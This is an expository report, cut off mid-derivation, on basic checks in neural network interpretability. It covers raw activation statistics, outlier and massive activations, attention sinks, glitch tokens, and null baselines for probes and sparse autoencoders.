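# Missing Basic Measurements in Neural Network Interpretability: Why They Go Unmade and How to Find Them

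## What a basic measurement is and what it is for

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that studies what happens inside neural networks and tries to explain it in terms people can understand. Anyone who runs a network can print every number in it, but a large language model contains billions of unlabeled numbers. Researchers have therefore built methods that condense them into statements such as "this model represents whether a request is harmful". A basic measurement is a simple check that lets a reader judge how much to trust such a statement, such as a plot of the raw numbers or a run of the same method on an untrained network. The check usually takes far less work than the method it accompanies, yet researchers have often published the method first and the check much later.

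### Inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. In Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized model from Meta, the list has 4,096 entries. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each with two parts. An attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then works on each token position separately. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the step through one layer as two additions, which in simplified notation are:

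x_mid = x_old + Attention(x_old, earlier positions)

x_new = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

Both parts add to the vector rather than replacing it, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers have added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). Every layer reads from it and adds to it. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by another matrix to get a score for each token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

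A network's weights are the entries of its matrices. Training sets them, and they then stay the same for every text. Activations are the numbers the network computes from a particular text, such as residual stream vectors and the outputs of neurons, the individual units of an MLP. A histogram of activations therefore depends on which texts were chosen as well as on the network, while a histogram of weights depends only on the network.

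A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* gives the examples of a text being Python code and a token being the last one in the phrase "Eiffel Tower". Researchers usually assume that a feature corresponds to a direction in activation space. An activation vector is then a point in a space of, for example, 4,096 dimensions, and a feature is an arrow in that space. The further the point lies along the arrow, the more strongly the feature is present. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, defend this assumption but grant that it "isn't a trivial claim". They also hypothesize that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them almost perpendicular directions. They call this superposition and demonstrated it in small artificial networks. Because the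 directions are not exactly perpendicular, one feature's presence looks like the slight presence of others. This interference stays low as long as few features are present at once.

### Probes, sparse autoencoders and their scores

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property from a network's activations. To train one, a researcher collects labelled texts, runs the network on each, records the activations at one layer, fits the classifier to part of the collection and tests it on the rest. Most probes are linear, which means they multiply each activation by a learned coefficient, add up the results and compare the total with a threshold. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) notes that a few hundred labelled examples are enough, which makes probes attractive for monitoring models in use. Researchers report either accuracy,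 the share of correct predictions, or AUC, the probability that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

To train a probe, the researcher has to name the property beforehand. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts without a list of properties. Its motive is that single neurons often make poor units of analysis: in a small language model, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, found one neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Their SAE rebuilds each activation vector x from a learned dictionary of directions:

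x ≈ x̂ = b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + fₙ(x)dₙ

Here b is a constant vector, each dᵢ is a direction in the dictionary, and fᵢ(x) is how strongly x activates that direction. Each item in the dictionary is called a latent, and it has a direction it writes and inputs that activate it. The encoder computes the strengths with a single matrix multiplication, then sets all negative results to zero. The dictionary may have many more latents than the vector has dimensions. Bricken and colleagues decomposed the activations of 512 neurons with dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 latents.

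Training minimizes the sum of two terms:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + fₙ(x))

The squared error pushes the SAE to copy x accurately. The second term penalizes active latents, and the researcher chooses its weight λ. If λ is zero, the SAE can copy x very closely by switching on hundreds of latents, but that description is no easier to read than x itself. If λ is very large, all latents stay off and the output is b for every input. Useful values lie in between, and each trades some accuracy for sparsity. Other designs drop the penalty and fix the number of active latents. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets to Preserve Interpretability* (2025) reports that in two such designs, the versions with 128 active latents tended to be less interpretable than those with 32.

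Many papers call latents "features", which assumes that a latent corresponds to something the network itself represents. That assumption needs evidence, so this report distinguishes between the two terms.

Two kinds of score dominate the judging of SAEs. Explained variance measures the copy: it is one minus the ratio of the squared error to the total squared deviation of the activations from their mean. A reconstruction that always returns the mean scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. (A related figure, loss recovered, comes from putting the reconstruction back into the network in place of the real activations and measuring how much of the ability to predict the next token survives.)

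The auto-interpretability score measures how well a verbal description captures a latent. It comes from OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, in which GPT-4 described every neuron in GPT-2, an older model, and then predicted each neuron's activations from its description. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) built a cheaper version for SAEs in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They record where a latent is active in a sample of 10 million tokens, show a language model 40 short passages that activate it, and have the model write a description. One latent's description included "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change". A scoring model then gets the description and further passages, and has to pick out either the passages that activate the latent (detection) or those in which the active tokens are correctly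 marked (fuzzing). If half of the passages are active, random guessing scores 0.5.

The score also depends on which passages the experimenter samples. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports that scores fell significantly when it used only random passages instead of a mixture of top-activating and random ones, although its latents still scored higher than the alternatives. A good description of when a latent activates also does not show whether the network uses it.

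### Five kinds of basic measurement

A *descriptive statistic* summarizes the raw numbers without relying on any interpretability method, such as a mean, a histogram, or the norm (length) of the vectors at each layer. Researchers compute it to see what the numbers look like before any method has transformed them. Most methods assume something about the numbers, for instance that no single coordinate is far larger than all the others, and a histogram can confirm or refute that in minutes.

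A *null baseline* is the score a method gets when the structure it looks for is absent by construction. To measure it, one can shuffle the labels before training a probe, or replace the trained network with one with random weights. Shuffling tends to bring a score down to chance. In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), a probe for the emotion in a text scored 10.6% after shuffling, where guessing scores 10.0%. Random weights can be a harder test. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) found that SAE scores on untrained networks were often close to those on trained ones.

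A *simple-method baseline* is the score of the simplest well-tuned method that does the same job. It shows whether the more elaborate method adds anything. The simple method has to be well tuned because almost any method looks good next to a poorly tuned one. For probes on text, the usual comparison is a classifier that uses only word counts, with less weight on words that occur in most texts (the standard formula is TF-IDF). On the emotion task, this classifier reached 54.6% and the probe reached 63.6%, so the probe gained nine points over word counts, compared with more than 53 over chance.

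A *test against ground truth* checks a method's output against the correct answer, which the experimenter knows from having built the system or the data. Nobody has a list of the true features of an ordinary language model, which is why the work on superposition used synthetic data. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single satisfactory measure of SAE quality and did not find one, but they write that toy models with known answers were "crucial to our early progress". Failure on a toy model is hard to explain away, even though success there doesn't guarantee success on a language model.

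The term *standard curve* comes from laboratory chemistry. To find how much of a substance a sample contains, a chemist first measures the instrument's response at a series of known concentrations, draws the curve, and then locates the sample on it. In interpretability, a standard curve is a response measured over the whole range of a variable, such as the layer, dictionary size or amount of training data. It shows where a single reading lies and whether a different setting would have led to a different conclusion. For example, the emotion probe scored 58.7% with 80 training examples per emotion, 61.6% with 160, 63.2% with 240 and 63.6% with 320. The last score alone would not show that the curve had nearly flattened and that more examples of the same kind would probably have added little.

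### Reading a score of 90%

A hypothetical example shows why a single number means little on its own. A researcher trains a probe on a language model's activations to identify complaints among messages to a company, tests it on 1,000 new messages, and reports 90% accuracy.

Suppose that 880 of the 1,000 messages are not complaints. A program that always answers "not a complaint", the majority-class guess, scores 88%. The probe gets 20 more messages right. The sampling error of a score near 90% on 1,000 messages is about one point, so this two-point lead is somewhat uncertain.

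Suppose instead that complaints make up half of the messages, so the majority guess scores only 50%, but the same probe scores 89% on an untrained copy of the network. This can happen because a network with random weights still preserves information about its input, and a classifier can recover enough of it to recognize a complaint. The language model's training would then account for only one percentage point, and the 90% would not show that the model had learned what a complaint is.

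Or suppose that a classifier based on word counts scores 91%, because complaints contain words like "refund" and "broken". The probe might still be detecting something subtler than vocabulary, but its accuracy gives no reason to think so. A company that only wants to sort its messages should use the word-count classifier.

Baselines can also make a result more convincing. If the majority guess had scored 50%, the untrained network 55% and word counts 60%, the same 90% would be strong evidence that the trained network makes the property easy to read off.

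Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, asks of a made-up score of 87.8, "Is that a high/low number?" In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a linear probe on GPT-2 labelled entity types with almost the same accuracy, 87.81%. That was high, because the majority guess scored 15.91% and the same probe on a randomly initialized GPT-2 scored 29.81%. On coreference, deciding whether two expressions refer to the same thing, the linear probe scored 81.21%, but the majority guess and the random network both scored 78.33%. The probe therefore beat the random network by 58 points on entity types and by about 3 on coreference, although its accuracies on the two tasks were only about 7 points apart.

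Classifiers based on word counts do not always come close to matching a probe. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) tried several classifiers based on word statistics, and the best of them did significantly worse than the paper's probe on the evaluation data. The outcome varies by task, so researchers have to run the comparison each time. According to Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, such controls are still rare in work on probes that predict whether a model's answer will be correct, where accuracies of 80–90% are typical. Kazei's probe on one small model, Qwen3-1.7B, beat the strongest classifier without access to the activations by about three points at most.

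### What "unmade" can mean

In the simplest sense, a measurement is unmade when nobody has ever made it. This is also the hardest sense to establish, because a literature search can't rule out that someone made the measurement and didn't publish it.

Such plots exist, but a measurement that was never published is as unavailable to other researchers as one that was never made. Sometimes a paper mentions one briefly. In footnotes to their 2021 paper, Elhage and colleagues say that they analysed how the token vectors of large models spread over the available dimensions and found the spread concentrated in a small fraction of them. They also mention that some MLP neurons have input and output weights pointing in nearly opposite directions. The footnotes give neither the curves nor a count of the neurons, so a reader who wants to know the size of either effect has to repeat the work.

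In other cases the measurement is public, but the people who needed it did not look where it was published. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, describe two research communities that developed in parallel. One called its work mechanistic interpretability and published much of it on blogs and forums, which research databases do not list. The other came from natural language processing, published through academic channels and was at first mostly unaware of the blogs. When the two met, researchers from natural language processing complained that the newcomers were "rediscovering" established methods. A check can therefore be routine in one literature and missing from another. Belinkov's review cites studies from 2018 that had already trained probes on randomized networks to see how much of a score came from the network's training. In 2025, Heap and colleagues still had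 to argue that randomized baselines should become routine for SAEs.

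## Looking at the raw numbers first

Probes, SAEs and similarity scores all take a network's raw numbers as input, so the natural first check is to plot those numbers. In many language models, a handful of coordinates have values hundreds or thousands of times the typical size, which distorts any method that squares, multiplies or averages. Researchers came across these values repeatedly between 2020 and 2024, often while working on something else, and gave them at least five different names.

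### What to plot

The norm of the residual stream is a good place to start. A researcher runs the model on a hundred or so texts, computes the length of the vector at every layer, and plots separate lines for the first token, punctuation and everything else. The separate lines matter because an average over positions can hide one very unusual token among thousands.

Next come histograms, one for each coordinate of the vector. (With thousands of coordinates, the mean, standard deviation and maximum of each will do.) A single pooled histogram is a poor substitute. In a model with 768 coordinates, one abnormal coordinate supplies 0.13% of the numbers, a bar too short to see. Kurtosis condenses the shape of a histogram into one figure:

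kurtosis = mean of (x − μ)⁴ ÷ [mean of (x − μ)²]²

Here μ is the mean of x. A Gaussian distribution has a kurtosis of 3, and the logistic distribution, which has heavier tails, has a kurtosis of 4.2. Extreme values dominate the result because each deviation from the mean is raised to the fourth power. A list of 767 random entries of ±1 has a kurtosis of about 1, and adding a single entry of 50 raises it to about 450.

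The remaining plots concern the weights. Each weight matrix stretches some input directions more than others, and its singular values are the stretching factors, sorted by size. The Marchenko–Pastur law predicts their distribution for a matrix of independent random numbers, so a departure from that distribution is a sign of structure. Another useful plot shows the norm of each matrix by depth, separating the matrices that read from the residual stream from those that write to it.

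### A catalogue of GPT-2

Most of these plots appear in *Basic Facts about Language Model Internals*, a post on the GPT-2 family by the AI safety company Conjecture. It was published in January 2023, almost four years after OpenAI announced GPT-2. Conjecture's researchers remarked that anyone who had the models on a hard drive had "easy and often trivial access to these facts", yet few people had tried to catalogue them.

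Conjecture found that residual stream activations looked nearly Gaussian, apart from a few extreme outliers in the same coordinates for every token and in block after block. Weights also looked Gaussian, with no outliers except in the parameters of LayerNorm, which rescales the vector before each block reads it. The matrices that write to the residual stream grew with depth, while those that read from it stayed roughly constant or dropped early and then levelled off. Conjecture could not explain the outliers but guessed, among other things, that they served as a kind of large-scale bias or as scratch space.

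The singular values followed a power law over most of their range, which is far from what a Gaussian random matrix would give. The researchers noticed that this seems to conflict with the Gaussian histogram of the same weights. Both can be true because a histogram ignores each number's position in the matrix. Shuffling all the entries would leave the histogram unchanged but largely remove the power law.

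Readers corrected the post in the comments. Several thought that the curves had heavier tails than a Gaussian, and one found that exponential decays fitted well. Sums of many small independent contributions tend towards a Gaussian, which Conjecture had given as a reason for the shape of the activations. One commenter argued that heavier tails count against the picture of a model as a large collection of small independent rules. Another pointed out that *LLM.int8()* (Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) had described the outliers five months earlier.

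Conjecture accepted the point about the tails in February, in *Basic facts about language models during training* (2023), and placed GPT-2's activations somewhere between the logistic and the Gaussian. This sequel used Pythia, a family of models for which EleutherAI had saved 142 checkpoints each during training. Most weight matrices started out Gaussian and developed heavier tails early, the attention weights at about step 20,000 of 140,000. The sequel also measured how far the weights move during training, which the first post had left open. The largest activations grew quickly, peaked and then slowly declined. Across the model's depth, they were small in the first two blocks, reached full size by the third or fourth, stayed level through the middle, and were small again at the end.

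A follow-up by another researcher fitted a range of curves to each layer of three GPT-2 and three Pythia models. The logistic and its close relatives fitted best 85% of the time in Pythia, while 37% of the GPT-2 distributions had even heavier tails. The researcher found small secondary humps beside the main peak but no isolated outliers, even in GPT-2. Work that examined GPT-2 one coordinate at a time had found outliers there in 2021, so pooling the coordinates may explain the disagreement.

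### The narrow cone

The earliest sign of trouble was a strange result about similarity. Researchers often compare two activation vectors u and v by their cosine similarity, the dot product divided by the product of the lengths:

cos(u, v) = u·v ÷ (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) found that any two words in GPT-2's last layer had an average cosine similarity of almost 1, and interpreted this to mean that all words occupy a narrow cone. Other work found that similarity scores from the last layers of several models hardly agreed with human judgments of which words are alike, as if those layers had lost the meaning of words.

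A small calculation shows how one coordinate can produce such a cone. Take two unrelated vectors of 768 entries, the width of the smallest GPT-2. In each, 767 entries are independently +1 or −1 at random, and the remaining entry is 50 in both. In the dot product the random entries cancel, give or take about 28, which leaves 50 × 50 = 2,500. The squared length of each vector is 767 + 2,500 = 3,267. So:

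cos(u, v) ≈ 2,500 ÷ 3,267 ≈ 0.77

Without the shared entry, the similarity is about 0. A constant entry raises every similarity by about the same amount. If the entry were +50 for half of the tokens and −50 for the other half, the similarity would be about 0.77 for two tokens with the same sign and about −0.77 for two with opposite signs, and the other 767 entries would barely affect which tokens looked alike.

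Real models are like this. In November 2020, *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings* reported "outlier neurons" in BERT and RoBERTa, two widely used models of the time, and identified them as a major cause of the cone. The paper traced them to LayerNorm and to the vectors that tell the model each token's position. Six months later, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) reported in *BERT Busters* that the base version of BERT had two outlier dimensions, numbers 308 and 381. Setting the 48 LayerNorm parameters for those dimensions to zero raised the model's prediction loss from 2.30 to 4.53, while zeroing 48 parameters at random positions raised it only to 2.31.

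Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, then measured how much each coordinate contributes to cosine similarity. They averaged uᵢvᵢ ÷ (‖u‖ ‖v‖) for each coordinate i over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia text. In GPT-2's last layer, three of the 768 coordinates accounted for 97% of the average similarity. In two layers of XLNet, a single coordinate accounted for at least 99%. They also checked whether these "rogue dimensions" determine which pairs look similar. When they removed one coordinate from BERT's eleventh layer, the similarities computed from the other 767 explained under 5% of the variance in the original similarities.

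Standardizing each coordinate, by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, corrects this. Timkey and van Schijndel found that similarity scores then agreed better with human judgments in almost every layer, and that the last layers did as well as the middle ones or better, so the representations had contained word meaning that the raw scores obscured. They also found that in GPT-2 and XLNet the coordinates that dominate similarity hardly affect the model's predictions. Kovaleva and colleagues did damage models by disabling outlier dimensions, but they disabled them in all layers at once. Timkey and van Schijndel zeroed single coordinates in single layers near the end, where few later computations remain to be disturbed.

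### Why compression failed

Engineers ran into the same values when they tried to shrink large models. To store activations in 8 bits instead of 16, a common method multiplies them by 127 divided by the largest absolute value, then rounds to whole numbers. If all values lie between −1 and 1, they can take 255 levels. If one value is 50, the multiplier drops from 127 to 2.54, and everything between −1 and 1 rounds to one of seven whole numbers, from −3 to 3.

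Dettmers and colleagues measured the damage in models of increasing size using perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. This compression method raised the perplexity of a 13-billion-parameter model from 12.45 to 19.08, worse than the 14.59 of a compressed model half the size. In the 6.7-billion-parameter model, they counted about 150,000 outliers per sequence, all in six dimensions. Setting these dimensions to zero raised perplexity by 600–1,000%, while doing the same to an equal number of random dimensions raised it by about 0.1%. They solved the problem by keeping the outlier dimensions at 16 bits and compressing the other 99.9% of the values, which brought the 13-billion-parameter model back to 12.45.

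Earlier compression studies had tested models with at most 350 million parameters. The method worked tolerably on mid-sized models and failed on larger ones, so nobody could have found the problem at the sizes then in use.

### Sinks, registers and massive activations

In September 2023, two groups found related oddities in different kinds of model. In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) wanted a chatbot to handle endless text by keeping only the most recent tokens in memory. The models broke down once the first few tokens dropped out of memory. Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 5,158 with only the last 1,024 tokens in memory, but 5.40 with the first four tokens and the last 1,020. Replacing the first four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so their content mattered little.

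Each attention head in a block divides its attention among the available tokens, and the shares have to add up to one. Xiao and colleagues argued that when no earlier token is relevant, the head still has to put its attention somewhere, and the first token is convenient because every later token can attend to it. They called such tokens attention sinks. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink in Transformers*, review more than 200 studies of them and note that BERT also directs much of its attention to the markers that separate sentences.

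Vision transformers cut an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) traced artifacts in maps of what these models attend to back to tokens with very high norms, mostly in uninformative background areas. They hypothesized that the models reuse these patches for internal computation. When they added a few empty tokens, called registers, for this purpose and retrained the models, the maps became smooth. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) removes the high norms without retraining by editing the neurons that create them.

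*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) defines outliers as tokens whose norm is above the 98th percentile for each model. This rule marks 2% of tokens as outliers in any model, even one with no abnormal tokens, so researchers still need to check a histogram of the norms to see whether the outliers form a separate group.

For language models, *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) finally plotted the size of every activation by token and coordinate. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest was about 2,600, while the median was 0.2. At most four of the roughly 40,000 activations in each plot were massive, and they were always in coordinates 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first period or line break. Setting these four activations to zero at one layer made the model's perplexity infinite, while setting them to their average values left it at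 5.47. The model therefore depends on these values, but they don't carry information about the text. This makes them biases, which was one of Conjecture's guesses a year earlier.

It is less clear whether these are the outliers that Dettmers and colleagues found. Sun, Chen and colleagues applied the earlier definition to LLaMA2-7B and 13B, found 10 and 25 outlier dimensions, and saw no overlap with the coordinates of the massive activations. But that definition requires large values at 6% or more of tokens, and a massive activation may occur at one token in 4,096. The lack of overlap therefore shows only that the massive coordinates are not also large at many other tokens. This is a reason to plot activations by token as well as by coordinate.

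Massive activations can also distort an SAE's scores. The squares of the four largest values in LLaMA2-7B add up to about 10.1 million. A sequence of 4,096 tokens has 16.8 million activations in that layer, and if the rest have a typical size of about 0.3, which fits the median, their squares add up to about 1.5 million. A reconstruction that copied the four largest values and returned the mean for everything else would then have an explained variance of about 0.87. A researcher can avoid this by leaving out the affected tokens or rescaling the vectors, but only after noticing the massive activations.

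### The 2026 account of cause and function

In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) tracked the large values through Llama and Qwen models and found a "rise-plateau-fall" pattern. Conjecture had plotted the same inverted U for Pythia three years earlier. One or two early MLP blocks write the values into the residual stream. The values stay there because later blocks only add to the stream, and the middle blocks add very little to those coordinates. Near the end, one or a few blocks cancel them by writing nearly opposite values. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also reports that the values appear abruptly in one layer.

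The MLPs in these models can produce such jumps because they multiply two functions of the same input. For a normalized input vector h, the output is:

y = W_down [SiLU(W_gate h) × (W_up h)]

The three W's are weight matrices, and the multiplication inside the brackets goes entry by entry. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero. If h grows in a direction that both W_gate and W_up respond to, both factors grow with it, so the output grows quadratically. Only the few tokens whose vectors point in this direction get a huge output. The first token is nearly always one of them. It can attend only to itself, so the attention block applies the same transformation to it in every text, which turns its vector towards this direction. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that, in seven models, over 98% of the vocabulary produced massive activations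 when placed first.

Normalization links the large values to attention sinks. It rescales each vector to a fixed length before the vector enters a block. If two coordinates are enormous, they take up almost all of that length and the rest shrink to nearly zero, so the next block receives almost the same vector for every token with massive activations. Attention heads can then learn to use this nearly constant vector as a default target for surplus attention.

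This link is not necessary, though. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch, changing one design choice at a time. The sink ratio in the table measures how widespread attention sinks are.

| Design | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalization after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Input-dependent gate on attention output | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
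| Trained only on predictions at positions 1,024–4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

Extra normalization removed most of the large activations but left the attention sinks in place. Training only on predictions with a long context made sinks rare, while the largest activation grew tenfold. Neither change made the model worse at predicting text. Adding a gate that lets the model turn down a head's output directly almost eliminated the sinks, which suggests that models without a gate use sinks as a workaround to do the same thing. These models were trained on 100 billion tokens, far fewer than the original Llama models, but the standard design still reproduced both the sinks and the large activations.

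In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (October 2026), Mao, Chen and colleagues disputed the March account's assumption that SiLU leaves its input almost unchanged for the tokens in question. They found this approximately true in only one of six models. Their own derivation doesn't use the assumption. For a large enough input, each neuron is either fully on or fully off, and the output still grows with the square of the input.

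Plotting the block's input revealed what triggers the massive activations. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, coordinate 894 of the first token's normalized vector was 8.8, and all others were below 2 in absolute value. Feeding the block random vectors also produced massive activations when the largest entry was moved to coordinate 894, but not when it was moved to coordinate 0 or 1742. This is consistent with the weights, since 894 is the input coordinate, out of 2,048, whose effect is most concentrated in a single column of W_down. Mao and colleagues confirmed the pattern in models from four families.

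### Tokens nearest the centre

The same kind of inspection is useful for embeddings, the vectors with which a model represents each token before the first layer. In early 2023 Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins listed the tokens whose embeddings were nearest the centre of the embedding space of GPT-J, an open model that shares its vocabulary with GPT-2 and GPT-3. They expected ordinary words but found strings such as " SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username. When they prompted a GPT-3 model to repeat that string, it output "distribute". Other strings on the list led to evasive or insulting replies. People soon called these tokens glitch tokens.

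The likely cause is that developers build the vocabulary from one collection of text, where these strings are common enough to get their own tokens, and train the model on another, where they hardly occur. Training then barely changes their embeddings, and the model never learns how to handle them. Users had been able to type these strings into GPT-3 for more than two years, but no benchmark included them.

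Sander Land and Max Bartolo turned the discovery into a routine search in *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024). They ranked every token by simple measures computed from the embedding weights, such as the norm, and prompted the model to repeat the most suspicious ones. They found under-trained tokens in models from many developers. The ranking needs no text and takes little computation, so a developer can run it before releasing a model.

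Barely trained tokens also appeared in work on massive activations. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues placed each of Llama 3 8B's 128,256 tokens at the start of a text, all but 300 produced massive activations. Across the models they tested, the exceptions were mainly rare characters from scripts with little training text, and these tokens' embeddings were still close to their initial values.

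## Running the method where there is nothing to find

After a histogram of a method's inputs, the next check is a null baseline for its output, which is the score the method gets when the structure it looks for has been removed. If that score is almost as good as the original, the original score was weak evidence for the structure.

A well-known early example comes from saliency maps, which are heat maps of the pixels that most influenced an image classifier's decision. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced the classifiers' trained weights with random ones and drew the maps again. Simple gradient maps changed, as they should. Maps from a popular method called Guided Backpropagation stayed nearly the same and still showed the object's outline, much like the output of an edge detector, which needs no training. Maps from trained classifiers alone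 could not have revealed this, because a map that highlights the right object looks trustworthy.

### Choosing what to destroy

The researcher first decides what the claim is about, because each kind of randomization answers a different question.

| What the researcher randomizes | What a nearly unchanged score would suggest |
|---|---|
| All the network's weights | The score does not depend on the network's training |
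| All weights except the token embeddings | The score depends at most on the trained vector for each token |
| The weights of one block | The score does not depend on what that block learned |
| The directions in an SAE's dictionary | The score does not depend on which directions the SAE learned |
| The labels | The score comes from fitting noise |

Everything else stays the same, including the texts, the number of latents and the scoring model. The typical size of the weights should also match the trained network's, since a newly initialized network's weights can be much larger or smaller.

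The next step is to rerun the whole pipeline on the randomized network. For an SAE, this means training a new SAE on that network's activations, describing its latents and scoring the descriptions. Reusing the old SAE would make the test too easy to pass, because an SAE trained on one network will reconstruct another network's activations badly, regardless of what either network has learned.

Finally, the researcher compares the full distributions of scores, because very different distributions can have the same average. For example, a hundred latents that all score 0.8 have the same average as fifty that score 1.0 and fifty that score 0.6.

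### SAEs on untrained Pythia models

Heap and colleagues applied this test to SAEs on five Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each model:

- the trained model
- a model with every weight matrix redrawn from a Gaussian with the trained matrix's mean and variance
- the same, but with the trained embeddings left in place
- the model as it was before its first training step
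- a control, in which the trained model received fresh random noise in place of each token's vector, so that a word had a different vector every time it occurred

They trained SAEs on the residual stream at several depths, using 100 million tokens of text. Each SAE had 64 times as many latents as the residual stream had dimensions, with 32 active at a time. They drew 100 latents at random from each SAE, had Llama 3.1 70B describe them, and scored the descriptions by fuzzing.

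In the largest model, the results for the trained network and the three randomized ones overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. The randomized networks' explained variance also tended to be closer to the trained network's than to the control's. In the smallest model, the randomized versions had lower interpretability scores than the trained one, and the gap narrowed as models grew. Training on ten times as much text did not change these results. In the 1-billion-parameter model, Heap and colleagues also trained deliberately poor SAEs, with only twice as many latents as vector entries and four active at a time. These SAEs reconstructed activations clearly worse, but their latents got similar interpretability scores, so the score barely depended on the quality of the SAE either.

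The choice of null mattered too. The models saved before training differed more from the trained models than the redrawn ones did, probably because their weights had a different size. If the models saved before training had been the only null, part of the gap would have looked like an effect of learning. Randomized networks don't provide a useful null for loss recovered, a common metric, because they predict text so badly that replacing their activations makes little difference.

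Heap and colleagues had expected the latents themselves to differ, so they measured how many different tokens activate each one. If p(t) is the share of a latent's total activation that falls on token t, the entropy is:

H = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t)

A latent that responds to one token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3. Average entropy rose with depth in the trained models, but in the randomized ones it was mostly lower and did not rise. For example, a latent from an untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model responded to the word "trainers" whether it meant tennis coaches, patient simulators or running shoes.

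Plotting each latent's entropy against its score showed a difference between the trained and randomized networks that the averages had not. Latents that responded to many tokens tended to have poor descriptions in the randomized networks, but some in the trained network had accurate ones. These are the best candidates for something the network learned, and averaging over all latents hides them.

Heap and colleagues released the paper in January 2025 as *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers* and presented it at the 2026 ICLR conference under its present title, which is about metrics. The new title is more accurate because the problem is in the score, which is about as high for a dictionary of single words as for one that also contains more abstract latents. The latent for "trainers" is a correct finding, since the word was in the text and the untrained network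 gave it a recognizable vector. A researcher who concluded from the first title that SAEs invent features might give up SAEs rather than look for a better score.

### Freezing parts of the SAE

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and randomized the SAE. (The other half of their paper tests SAEs on synthetic data.) They built three baselines, in which "decoder" means the dictionary of directions that the latents write:

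- **Frozen decoder:** the written directions are random and never change, so the encoder has to learn to make use of them.
- **Frozen encoder:** each latent responds to a random direction, and training adjusts only its threshold and what it writes.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the written directions start out random and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.

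Most of the experiments used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, and SAEs with 73,728 latents. Each training run took about 12 hours on one GPU.

According to the paper's summary, the baselines match fully trained SAEs. The baselines scored 0.79 on explained variance, against 0.85 for the trained SAEs, 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. Sparse probing picks the latent that best separates texts with a given property from texts without it, then measures how accurately that latent classifies texts. Causal editing replaces some of the latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" and checks whether the model now gives Japan as the country Paris is in, while still giving French as the language spoken there. The causal editing score averages how well the edit makes the intended change and how well it preserves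 everything else.

The summary uses the best baseline for each metric, so its four results do not all come from the same baseline. The table shows results for one SAE design, averaged over three runs. The last row gives the score of a method that contributes nothing.

| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
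| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| No contribution | 0 | 0.50 | about 0.50 |

An edit that changes nothing scores 0.50 on causal editing by definition, because it fails completely on the first part of the score and succeeds completely on the second. On this scale, the frozen decoder barely edits anything, although its probing score is close to the trained SAE's. At layer 19 of the same model, the trained SAE scored 0.51 and the baselines scored between 0.49 and 0.51. They match there only because none of them does much better than making no edit.

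The soft-frozen decoder has the strongest results, so it matters how random it really is. A direction d at the limit of the constraint has the form:

d = 0.8r + 0.6u

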